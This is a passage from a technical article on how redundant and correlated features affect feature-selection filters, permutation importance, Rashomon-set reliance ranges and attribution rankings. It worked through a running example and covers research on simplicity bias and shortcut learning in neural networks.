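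As a result, mRMR ranks a pure noise feature, which scores zero, above B. With A and C selected, B scores −0.056, still below noise. If mRMR then picks a noise feature third, B's average overlap with the selected set falls, and its score rises to 0.140. An analyst who reads the mRMR order as a ranking of importance would conclude that B, a copy of the best feature, matters less than one noise feature but more than another.

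#### One likelihood behind many filters

Until 2012, researchers mostly designed such rules by hand. Brown and colleagues showed that many of them approximate a single objective, the probability that a model gives to the correct labels. Suppose a model $q$ uses only a selected set of features $X_S$ and ignores the rest, $X_R$. With enough data, its log loss approaches a sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y|x_S)}{q(y|x_S)}\right] + I(X_R;Y|X_S) + H(Y|X).$$

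The first term is the loss from a model that uses the selected features badly. The second is the information in the features left out, and the third is uncertainty that no feature can remove. Only the second depends on the choice of features alone, and a filter is meant to make it small. Choosing A and B, the two features with the highest symmetrical uncertainty, makes the second term 0.105 bits. Choosing A and C, or B and C, makes it zero.

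Adding the feature with the highest $I(X_k;Y|X_S)$ at each step reduces the second term as fast as possible. Since the exact score needs too much data, most filters use an approximation built from pairs of features:

$$J(X_k) = I(X_k;Y) - \beta\sum_{X_j \in S} I(X_k;X_j) + \gamma\sum_{X_j \in S} I(X_k;X_j|Y).$$

The last sum adds back the overlap among examples with the same label, such as the errors that A and B share. The filters differ mainly in their values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and each choice implies an assumption about the data. Setting $\gamma$ to zero assumes that features are independent among examples with the same label, which holds for A and C but not for A and B. Brown and colleagues use this assumption to refute an earlier claim that mRMR, which sets $\gamma$ to zero, is equivalent to the exact conditional score.

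The table applies several filters to the running example, where $n$ is the number of features already selected. JMI stands for joint mutual information and CIFE for conditional infomax feature extraction. Conditional mutual information maximization (CMIM) doesn't fit the formula. It scores a candidate given each selected feature in turn and keeps the lowest score.

| Filter | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | C after A | B after A | B after A and C |
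|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information alone | 0 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Battiti's filter, at its usual setting | 1 | 0 | 0.105 | −0.469 | −0.642 |
| mRMR | $1/n$ | 0 | 0.105 | −0.469 | −0.056 |
| JMI | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | 0.105 | 0 | 0.179 |
| CIFE | 1 | 1 | 0.105 | 0 | −0.173 |
| CMIM | – | – | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact conditional score | – | – | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |

Every filter except plain mutual information selects C second. These filters then give B different scores, and only CMIM gives the exact value of zero. JMI averages B's complete redundancy with A and its partial redundancy with C, so it scores B at 0.179 bits. It would select B ahead of a new feature that matched Y 65% of the time and whose errors were independent of the other features' errors, even though only the new feature would add information about Y.

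JMI nevertheless had the best average rank for accuracy when Brown and colleagues compared nine filters on 15 datasets, selecting ten features each time and testing them with a nearest-neighbour classifier. JMI's average rank was 2.6, mRMR came second with 3.6, and Battiti's filter had 6.5. Brown and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the $1/n$ factor. Without it, the redundancy sum grows with every feature selected until it overwhelms relevance.

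On two larger datasets, leaving out the last sum and trying to compute the exact score both led to higher error rates. On Madelon, which was designed so that features are useful only in combination, 82% of the features chosen by mRMR, which leaves out the sum, were decoys. Its error rate was 36%, compared with 9.5% for JMI. On Gisette, a handwriting dataset with 5,000 features, the exact conditional score could select only 13 features before all the others looked equally irrelevant, even with 6,000 training examples. Its error rate was 8.1%, compared with 2.9% for both CMIM and mRMR.

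Redundancy also makes a filter look less consistent than it is. If a filter chooses A on one random sample of the data and B on another, the selected sets differ but contain the same information. Brown and colleagues measured consistency across 50 resamples of each dataset in two ways, one of which treats highly correlated features as similar. JMI and mRMR looked more stable on that measure than on the other.

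### Selection and explanation have different goals

A filter is meant to find a small set of features that predicts well, so it is right to keep A and drop B. Someone who wants to understand the data, like the biologist in Chen and colleagues' example who is looking for genes to test, may need to know about both, because B could be the gene that matters. Westphal and colleagues credit earlier papers by Catav and colleagues and by Janssen and colleagues with pointing out this conflict. When two features are perfectly correlated, the best selection includes only one, but an accurate account of how each reduces uncertainty about the label gives them equal importance.

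Those papers proposed rules for scores meant only to explain data. Under these rules, adding a copy of a feature doesn't reduce the original's importance. If three features are equally informative and two of them are identical, all three get the same importance. Westphal and colleagues object that such a score doesn't show that either of the identical features could be removed but the third could not. Symmetrical uncertainty has the same limitation, since A would score 0.531 whether or not B existed.

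They propose reporting three numbers for each feature: its information about the label alone, its synergy, and its redundancy. Synergy is the largest increase in the feature's score from conditioning on any set of other features. Redundancy is how far the score falls from that maximum when all the other features are known. A and B each have 0.531 bits of information, no synergy and 0.531 bits of redundancy. C has 0.278 bits of information, no synergy and 0.173 bits of redundancy. Information plus synergy minus redundancy equals the conditional score in the first table, which is 0 for A and B and 0.105 for C.

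Westphal and colleagues illustrate the idea with house prices in Northern California. Longitude and latitude each provide little information about price, but together they give an exact location, which is very informative. Longitude also overlaps with distance to the coast, since the coast runs roughly north to south. No single number can show both longitude's synergy with latitude and its redundancy with distance to the coast.

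These definitions also don't require a choice about how much of C's information is unique, because they use only differences between ordinary conditional scores. But the four parts no longer have their strict meaning. C's synergy is zero here, although some definitions within the original framework would assign 0.105 bits of synergy to A and C.

### Two wrong inferences about a network

Both goals differ from finding out what a trained network relies on. The network that outputs A relies only on A, but every score in this section treats A and B alike, apart from the arbitrary choice of which comes first. The scores would be the same for a network that output B instead or split its weight between the two.

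A high relevance score doesn't show that a network uses the feature. B scores well above C, yet the network that outputs A ignores B. The data can still help show that a network uses at least one of the pair. Without A and B, the lowest possible log loss is 0.722 bits, the uncertainty about Y that remains given C. If a network trained on all three features has a loss reliably below that on new data, it must use A, B or both.

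The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network doesn't use a feature because the feature's score is zero or a filter dropped it. A's conditional score is zero, although the network depends on it entirely. If B's column comes first, FCBF also drops A. Suppose A is an applicant's postcode and B is the same postcode in another format. An auditor who tests a lending network only on the features that the filter kept would change B, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use applicants' location. Treating a dropped feature as unused is sound only if the network was trained on just the selected features, because it can't use a column it never receives.

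An analyst can catch some of these errors by looking at both scores. A feature that scores high alone but zero given the rest, as A and B do, is redundant, so the analyst can mark the network's use of it as undetermined. But this check can fail when redundancy and synergy occur together. Westphal and colleagues describe a label that is the exclusive-or of two bits, $F_1$ and $F_2$, in a table that also contains $F_3$, a copy of $F_1$. Alone, $F_1$ gives no information about the label. It also adds none given $F_2$ and $F_3$, because $F_3$ has the same value. Both scores are therefore zero for $F_1$ and its copy, as they would be for noise, yet a network needs at least one of them to predict the label better than chance.

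## Why can the data not show which redundant feature a network uses?

Every score in the previous section either gave A and B the same value or separated them by column order. A better model-free score would not show which one a network uses, because networks can use A and B in completely different ways and still make identical predictions on every example the data could contain.

### Many networks, identical predictions

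The example is easiest to follow if each feature is coded as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. The log-odds of Y are the natural logarithm of the probability that Y is 1 divided by the probability that it is 0. A is right 90% of the time, so it shifts the log-odds by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 towards the value it indicates. C is right 80% of the time and shifts them by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Because the errors of A and C are independent, the two shifts add up, and the best possible prediction is

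$$\text{log-odds} = 2.197\,A + 1.386\,C.$$

This gives the same probabilities as before: 0.973 when A and C are both +1, and 0.692 when A is +1 and C is −1.

The simplest network that could make this prediction multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results: $w_A A + w_B B + w_C C$. Since B equals A in every example, this sum equals $(w_A + w_B)A + w_C C$. The network is therefore optimal whenever $w_C$ is 1.386 and $w_A + w_B$ is 2.197. For example, the weights on A and B could be 2.197 and 0, 0 and 2.197, 1.099 each, or 10 and −7.803. Either weight can be as large or as negative as we like, provided the two add up to 2.197.

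The same is true of deep networks. Take any network $f$ and any function $g$ of the inputs, and consider

$$f(x) + (A - B)\,g(x).$$

This network has the same output as $f$ on every example in which A and B agree, so it has the same loss on the training data, the test data and any future sample from the same source. Neither collecting more data of the same kind nor recording the network's predictions on it helps tell the two networks apart. They differ only on inputs where A and B disagree, which someone has to construct.

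### Identical predictions, different reliance

Permutation importance creates such inputs. All the networks in the table below have an accuracy of 0.90 and a log loss of 0.364 bits before any shuffling.

| Weights on A and B | Accuracy after shuffling A | Accuracy after shuffling B | Rise in log loss from shuffling A (bits) | Rise in log loss from shuffling B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.197 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.906 | 0 |
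| 1.099 and 1.099 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| 0 and 2.197 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.906 |
| 10 and −7.803 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 10.8 | 1.04 |

The first network behaves like the one described earlier that outputs A. Shuffling A reduces accuracy less in the network with equal weights. The shuffled A still matches B in half of the cases, and there the network keeps its usual accuracy of 90%. In the other half, A and B cancel out and C determines the output, which is right 80% of the time, so the average accuracy is 85%.

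Shuffling A and B together, so that they still match each other, lowers accuracy to 0.50 and raises log loss by 0.906 bits for every network in the table. Testing them one at a time could wrongly suggest that neither matters much to the equal-weight network. If we shuffle both but do so separately, they cancel out half the time, and the equal-weight network keeps an accuracy of 0.65.

Shuffling C raises the log loss of all four networks by the 0.238 bits calculated earlier and doesn't change their accuracy. The networks therefore rely on C equally, but differ in how much they rely on A and B individually.

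Accuracy is also a coarse measure here. Shuffling A lowers accuracy to exactly 0.85 for any weight on A between 0.405 and 1.792. Networks with weights of 0.5 and 1.7 on A would look equally reliant on it by accuracy, although shuffling A raises log loss by 0.03 bits for the first and 0.49 bits for the second.

For linear models scored by squared error, Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for reliance from the weights and the covariances between the variables. If the weights are optimal, it simplifies to

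$$MR = 1 + \frac{2\,w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{e_{\text{orig}}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on feature $X$ and $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary loss. The excess over 1 depends on the square of the weight. Splitting a weight evenly between two copies therefore leaves each with a quarter of the excess that a single feature would have, and half of the total disappears from the one-at-a-time results.

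### The range of reliance over all good models

If the data leave reliance undetermined, an analyst can still ask how much it could vary. Fisher and colleagues start with a class of models and a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the reference. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If $\mathcal{R}$ denotes this set, model class reliance is the range of reliance within it:

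$$\text{from } \min\{MR(f) : f \in \mathcal{R}\} \;\text{ to }\; \max\{MR(f) : f \in \mathcal{R}\}.$$

If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and an analyst can discard it with little loss in performance. If the bottom is high, every good model has to rely on it. Redundant features have a wide range.

Let the loss in the running example be the share of wrong guesses, let the reference be the best model, and set $\epsilon$ to zero. The ranges are:

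| Feature | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B shuffled together | 5 | 5 |

The last row shows that a good model cannot ignore both A and B. The first two rows alone do not rule this out, since each range starts at 1, the value for no reliance. The definition also applies to groups of features, so an analyst who suspects redundancy should compute the range for the group as well as for its members.

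The ranges also depend on choices unrelated to the network, such as $\epsilon$ and the loss. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, the Rashomon set includes a model that predicts 1 only when A and C are both +1. It is wrong 15% of the time, and its reliance on C is 2, so the range for C is no longer exactly 1. With log loss, the range for A has no upper limit, because weights such as 10 and −7.803 can grow without affecting the predictions on real examples. Fisher and colleagues' statistical guarantees assume that the loss has a maximum, and their methods for linear models can cap the weights' size.

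The range can be wide even when B is not an exact copy of A. If B differs from A at random in 1% of examples, A adds only 0.018 bits to the information in B and C. Any Rashomon set that allows an extra 0.018 bits of log loss therefore contains a model that ignores A, even though A is now strictly the better feature.

Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Outsiders could not shuffle its inputs, but they had criminal records from Broward County, Florida, with the scores it had assigned. Fisher and colleagues took a broad class of flexible models that predict the COMPAS score from those records, and computed how much the good ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good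 model in the class relies on these features exactly as much as COMPAS does, which the data can't confirm.

Computing the range requires finding the lowest and highest reliance among all good models, which Fisher and colleagues describe as an open problem for model classes that are already hard to fit optimally, such as neural networks. Even an exact range would show only how much a good network could rely on a feature, which for A is anywhere from not at all to entirely.

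### From a range to a distribution

A range computed from a small dataset can also be unstable. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, took 124 observations from the artificial classification problem Monk 3 and resampled them 500 times with replacement. The number of models in the Rashomon set varied from ten to over ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of the feature $X_2$ ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, on a scale where 0 means that a model doesn't use it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36. An analyst would conclude from the first resample that good models can ignore $X_2$, and from the second that they all need it.

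Donnelly and colleagues therefore average over resamples. For each resampled dataset $D_b$, they find its Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}_b$ and the share of models in it that give feature $j$ an importance $\phi_j$ of at most $k$. The average of these shares is the Rashomon importance distribution:

$$RID_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_{D_b}\left[\frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f, D_b) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}\right].$$

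A model counts for more if it is good on many resamples. This gives a full distribution of importance, which contains more information than two endpoints. For some classes, such as small decision trees, software can list every model in the Rashomon set, so the shares can be found by counting. For models with continuous weights, Donnelly and colleagues replace the count with a volume, usually measured in weight space.

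When features are redundant, measuring by volume gives results that depend on which weights we allow. In the running example, if all weights on A between 0 and 2.197 are equally common, then 18% of the optimal networks have a reliance of 5 on A, 63% have a reliance of 1.5, and 18% have a reliance of 1. If we instead allow the weights on A and B to be anywhere between −10 and 10, the shares become 46%, 8% and 46%, even though the data are the same.

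This matters less for Donnelly and colleagues' purpose, which is to learn about the process that generated the data. For instance, they use the distribution to look for genes associated with HIV load. But someone with a particular network can't treat these shares as probabilities, because training does not pick at random from all good models.

A separate distribution for each feature also hides the trade-off between A and B. Donnelly and colleagues describe earlier work by Dong and Rudin that calculates the importance of the variables for every model in a Rashomon set and plots each model as a point. For the networks above, the points would be at (5, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and (1, 5), where the two numbers are reliance on A and on B. The plot would show that networks that rely less on one feature rely more on the other.

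### Can one ranking be right for every network?

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, an unreviewed preprint from May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads claim to prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first is more important to the model. A stable ranking is the same for every model, and a complete ranking never leaves two features tied.

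To prove this, suppose that one good network gives A more importance than B, and another gives B more importance than A. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say A. If the ranking is stable, A also comes first for the second network. But a ranking that is faithful to the second network has to put B first, which is a contradiction.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't need completeness. A ranking faithful to the first network must put A above B, and one faithful to the second must put B above A, so no fixed ranking can be faithful to both, even if it allows ties. Caraker and colleagues summarize their result by saying that a ranking can have any two of the three properties. That is correct only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, in which a ranking may tie features but may not reverse the order a model gives them. A tie between A and B would then be faithful and stable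 but incomplete.

The result applies directly to model-free scores. Symmetrical uncertainty gives a dataset the same ranking whatever network is later trained on it, so it is stable by construction. It therefore cannot be faithful both to a network that uses A and to one that uses B. It scores A and B equally, and no model-free score can do better.

An explanation of one network should not be expected to stay the same for another, since the second network may rely on different features. Caraker and colleagues accept this, requiring faithfulness when explaining one model and stability when explaining what a whole class of models learns. They also note that a fixed model trained with a fixed random seed has a perfectly reproducible feature ranking.

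The proposed remedy is to train many models, usually at least 25, and average the importance scores. Suppose half of the networks trained on the running example follow only A and half follow only B. The average reliance is then 3 for both features, which describes the group fairly but is wrong for every network in it.

#### When do good models disagree?

The proof assumes that good models rank the features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues show that this follows from symmetry when swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, as swapping A and B does. If a network gives the two features unequal importance, swapping the weights attached to their inputs produces a second network with the same loss and the importance scores swapped. This argument applies to neural networks as well as other models, but it proves only that the second network exists, not that training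 would find it.

For their result about training, they assume that the procedure is random and treats the two features alike. Each order should then occur half the time if exact ties never happen, though they call their argument against ties informal. They also state the result for any correlated features, but correlation alone is not enough. If one feature is a better predictor, a training procedure that treats their columns alike can still favour it every time.

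Their experiments confirm this. They measured the flip rate, which is how often models trained with different random seeds disagree about which of two features is more important. In a set of loan applications, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but models with different seeds ranked them consistently because age was about three times as important. A simulation of features with unequal effects gave less clear results. For a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, one table in the preprint lists a flip rate of 48% and another lists zero.

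What high correlation does is make disagreement cheap. Take two standardized features with correlation $\rho$ in an optimal linear model, and move an amount $t$ of weight from one to the other. The mean squared error rises by

$$2(1-\rho)\,t^2.$$

When two features have a correlation of 0.98, shifting weight from one to the other, starting at the optimum, raises the loss by only one fiftieth as much as it would if they were uncorrelated. If the features are exact copies, the shift doesn't change the loss at all. Small chance differences in sampling or training can therefore move a lot of weight between correlated features, even when the optimum is unique.

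Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it doesn't test whether the assumptions describe real training.

#### A survey of 77 datasets

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They used Shapley values to compare the importance of features in pairs with an absolute correlation above 0.5. A pair counted as unstable if its less common order of importance occurred in more than 10% of the models, and a dataset counted as unstable if it had at least one such pair. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

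The preprint calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because a survey of 20 models will often miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. It gives the chance of detecting a borderline pair as 32% in some places and about 60% in others. The 32% figure is correct if the pair's less common order has a true frequency of 10%, and the 60% figure applies if that frequency is 15%.

A stable pair can also look unstable by chance, which matters because a dataset is counted if even one of its pairs looks unstable. A pair whose less common order has a true frequency of only 5% still has a 7.5% chance of looking unstable. If a dataset has 30 such pairs and they vary independently, the chance that at least one looks unstable is about 90%. So 68% may be too high or too low, and small and large datasets may differ partly because they have different numbers of pairs.

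All the models in the survey were also gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree was trained on a random 80% of the rows and 80% of the features. When Caraker and colleagues turned off this sampling in another experiment, all 50 models ranked the features identically. We therefore can't infer from the survey how often neural networks disagree.

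#### The evidence from neural networks

Caraker and colleagues claim that the impossibility holds for neural networks whenever training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant, but they don't derive how often this happens or how large the imbalance would be. They suggest a possible route to a proof for extremely wide networks, which they label a conjecture.

In one experiment, 20 small networks were trained from different random starting weights on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, many of which measure nearly the same thing, such as the perimeter and area of cell nuclei. Shapley values were estimated for each network by sampling. Of the 435 pairs of features, 380 (87%) were unstable, compared with 162 (37%) for boosted trees.

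The 87% is weak evidence about redundancy because it covers all pairs, including those with little correlation. Caraker and colleagues calculate in the preprint that in about 69% of the pairs in this dataset, or 301, both features belong to the same correlated group. Even if all of those pairs were unstable, at least 79 other unstable pairs must combine features from different groups, and redundancy within groups can't explain those. Networks may vary a lot from one run to the next on a dataset with only 569 examples.

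Some of the variation may also come from which examples were used for training and testing, since each seed had its own split according to the preprint's general description of its experiments. For boosted trees, fixing the split and changing only the seed reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102.

Caraker and colleagues also tested whether the disagreement came from the sampling used to estimate Shapley values. They kept one network fixed and repeated the estimate 20 times with different random samples. Only 47 pairs were unstable, and only 18 with larger samples, so most of the instability comes from differences between the networks.

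The most informative result is for one pair of features, the "worst perimeter" and "worst area" of the nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98. The two features were ranked in the less common order in 40% of the networks, and repeating the estimate on the fixed network never changed the order. So networks with the same design, trained on data from the same source, often differ in which of two near-duplicates matters more. This is only one pair, but the result is what we would expect from the A and B example.

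## Which of several redundant features do trained networks use?

Networks can make the same predictions while relying on different redundant features, so the features a network uses depend on how it was trained. When the features are copies of each other, how much the network relies on each one depends on the starting weights, the units of measurement and the optimizer, none of which affect symmetrical uncertainty. When the features carry the same information in different forms, networks tend to use the one that is easiest to learn, sometimes even when it predicts the label less well.

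### Copies and rescaled copies

We can work out the case of copies exactly for a linear model. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model outputs log-odds and the features are coded as +1 or −1, the step for the weight on A is

$$\Delta w_A = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,A],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $y$ is the label (1 or 0) and $p$ is the predicted probability that it is 1. The step for B is the same with B in place of A. If B equals A in every example, the two steps are identical throughout training. The difference between the weights therefore never changes, while their sum moves to its best value, 2.197. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at about 1.30 and 0.90.

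For the trained model to use only A, the weight on A would have to start 2.197 above the weight on B. Starting weights are usually much smaller than that, so plain gradient descent splits the weight between exact copies roughly evenly.

The same argument applies to any network in which every input feeds every unit of the first hidden layer. Each unit's weights for A and B receive the same steps, so the small random differences between them at the start remain after training. This may partly explain why Caraker and colleagues' networks often differed in which of two near-duplicate measurements of cell nuclei mattered more.

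Suppose B is A multiplied by ten, like a length in millimetres instead of centimetres. Each step for B's weight is ten times as large as the step for A's. If both weights start at zero, B's weight is always ten times A's, and B's values are also ten times as large, so B contributes 100 times as much to the output as A does. Symmetrical uncertainty is still 0.531 for both, since it depends only on which examples share a value.

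The table shows where training ends for three common set-ups, all starting from zero. C's weight is 1.386 in each case.

| Training on A, B = 10A and C | Weight on A | Weight on B | B's share of the joint contribution | Accuracy after shuffling A | Accuracy after shuffling B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.022 | 0.218 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Adam | 0.200 | 0.200 | 91% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
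| Gradient descent on standardized features | 1.099 | 1.099 | 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Standardizing a column means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which turns B back into an exact copy of A and removes the advantage. But standardizing works on one column at a time, so it can't correct for a quantity that appears in several columns. If one database supplies a blood pressure reading in ten identical columns and another supplies it in one, the ten columns together get ten elevenths of the weight.

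Adam is an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. This cancels the factor of ten between the two weights' gradients, so the weights grow at the same rate. B still contributes ten times as much as A because its values are ten times as large. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites general results that fit this calculation. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and Adam towards the one whose largest weight is smallest. For B = 10A, B would therefore contribute 100 times as much as A under gradient descent and 10 times as much under Adam.

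Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, which eventually makes the starting weights irrelevant. For exact copies trained with gradient descent, it gradually removes the initial difference, because an even split has a smaller sum of squares (2.4) than putting everything on one feature (4.8). For the rescaled copy, weight decay preserves the larger copy's advantage, because the sum of squares is again smallest when B contributes 100 times as much as A.

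Early in training, imperfect copies of a feature behave much like exact ones. Suppose B differs from A at random in 1% of examples, which gives the two a correlation of 0.98. A model trained on A and B with squared error should eventually put all its weight on A, the better feature. However, the sum of the weights approaches its final value 99 times as fast as the difference does. When the sum is 99% of the way there, the weights are about 0.41 on A and 0.38 on B, compared with final values of 0.8 and 0. Accuracy has already reached its maximum of 90% by then, so stopping when it levels off gives a model that relies on both features.

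### The same information in a simpler form

Redundant features often differ from one another. For example, an animal's colour and shape may both identify its species in a photograph, but a network needs a more complicated function to recognize the shape. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to find out which kind of feature a network uses in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

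Shah and colleagues' simplest feature is linear, with values between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other. Their more complex features are slabs. The values of a 5-slab feature fall into five separate intervals that alternate between the classes. A single cut-off can classify examples by the linear feature, whereas the 5-slab feature needs a function with at least four linear pieces. One dataset has one linear feature and 49 independent 5-slab features, and any one of the 50 determines the label. They rotated the data at random before training, so the networks did not receive the features as separate columns.

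To measure reliance, they scrambled whole groups of features by switching their values between examples, as Fisher and colleagues do. This let them scramble all the slabs together, so that the network could not use one slab in place of another.

Scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks to chance, with an AUC of 0.5. Scrambling all the slabs left the AUC at 1.0 and hardly changed the networks' output scores. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and even of a network with 2,000 hidden units trained on one linear feature and 249 complex ones. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs weren't too hard to learn.

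Shah and colleagues found a similar result with images. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias. Mutual information can't predict it in the first dataset, because every feature there carries the full 1 bit of information about the balanced label. Linear correlation is a worse measure of information, but it would predict the preference better here. The slabs are symmetrical, so their correlation with the label is zero, and only the linear feature has a nonzero correlation.

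#### A less informative feature can win

In another dataset, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less reliable by giving it a value between −0.1 and 0.1 in 10% of examples, regardless of class. A model using only this feature can reach at most 95% accuracy, because it has to guess on those examples and will be right about half the time. The other 49 features were 7-slabs, and each still determined the label.

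Shah and colleagues trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units, tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay by grid search. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and scrambling the noisy linear feature reduced it to about 50%. They concluded that the networks used only that feature. Networks trained on the slabs alone reached 100%, so adding the less predictive linear feature had made the networks less accurate.

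Mutual information with the label ranks these features in the opposite order, with 1 bit for each slab and 0.9 bits for the noisy linear feature. Symmetrical uncertainty gives the same order as mutual information if the analyst uses the same number of equally filled bins for every feature and the bins are narrow enough to separate the slabs.

Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% possible with the linear feature alone. The networks had apparently memorized most of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the slabs, so low training loss did not mean that they had found the better features.

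*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a similar preference in more realistic images whose texture determines their class. Networks learned from a few low-frequency components (broad variations in brightness), although the many high-frequency components that make up fine detail were more predictive. When the training set lacked the low-frequency shortcut, networks could learn the fine detail.

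#### Why gradient descent finds the linear feature

A 3-slab feature might be 0 for one class and either −1 or 1, equally often, for the other. Early in training, the examples at −1 and the examples at 1 push a weight on this feature in opposite directions, so their effects mostly cancel, whereas every example pushes the linear feature's weight in the same direction. By the time a hidden unit could begin to use the slabs, the network already classifies most examples correctly and the remaining gradient is small.

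Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. If one of the data's $d$ features is linear, one is a 3-slab and the rest are noise, training makes the weights on the linear feature roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab feature. The slab weights barely change from their starting values.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to any dataset in which the features are independent given the label, one feature separates the classes linearly, and the others separate them only nonlinearly. If training converges, an extremely wide network relies on the linear feature alone. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and starting weights that allow the hidden units to adapt to the data.

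The two proofs use different definitions of margin, which is why Shah and colleagues say that the networks sacrifice margin while Morwani and colleagues prove that their network maximizes it. Shah and colleagues mean the distance from an example to the decision boundary, which would be larger if the network used every feature. Morwani and colleagues mean the smallest output score in favour of the correct class when the total size of the weights is fixed, and a complicated boundary uses up more of that total.

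Morwani and colleagues also tested networks on real photographs, where nobody can list the features in advance. They looked for a small set of directions in the input that nearly determined a network's output, so that replacing everything outside those directions with content from another picture hardly changed it. They found such directions for networks trained on Imagenette, a small collection of everyday photographs, and on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds. New networks trained on what lay outside those directions were also accurate, so the images contained redundant information about the label that the original networks largely ignored.

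### Predictivity and availability

Simplicity is one of several properties that can make a feature easier to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A relevance score measures something close to predictivity, but not availability.

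Hermann and colleagues use datasets with two hidden features, which they call core and shortcut. The sign of the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matches it at most that often. They spread each feature across 100 inputs and varied its availability by amplifying it. Amplifying a feature means multiplying its values or repeating it in more columns. They also made some features less available by passing them through random nonlinear layers.

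They trained each network on 3,200 examples, then tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, including many in which the features indicated different labels. They compared the network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier. The difference, which they call shortcut bias, runs from −1 to 1.

When the features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. In one example the bias was 0.53, a strong preference but far from exclusive use. The bias increased with the number of layers for a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature.

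Linear models showed little bias. Hermann and colleagues' features have separate errors, so only one linear model is best. Multiplying a feature by ten only divides its best weight by ten, and a linear model trained for long enough will reach that weight. In the calculation for A and B = 10A, the features are copies, so many combinations of weights are equally good, and scale affects which one the model learns. Scale also affects a linear model when features are nearly interchangeable and training stops early. In a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, scale affects the result even when the features are not interchangeable.

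Hermann and colleagues derive a rule for how a feature's amplification and predictiveness trade off in a wide network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Let $a$ be a feature's amplification and $\mu$ the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, compared with 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The less predictive feature should therefore have more influence once it is amplified more than about 1.24 times as much as the other.

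The rule gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size. The rule depends on several approximations, and the difference between the features only appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so this difference may be tiny near the threshold.

The experiments with images don't depend on these approximations. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square whose colours indicated the label. The network favoured the larger object, and when the circle had four times the availability of the square, it favoured the circle even if the circle's colour predicted the label less well. On Waterbirds photographs, the background influenced networks more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks better at classifying birds on the wrong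 background.

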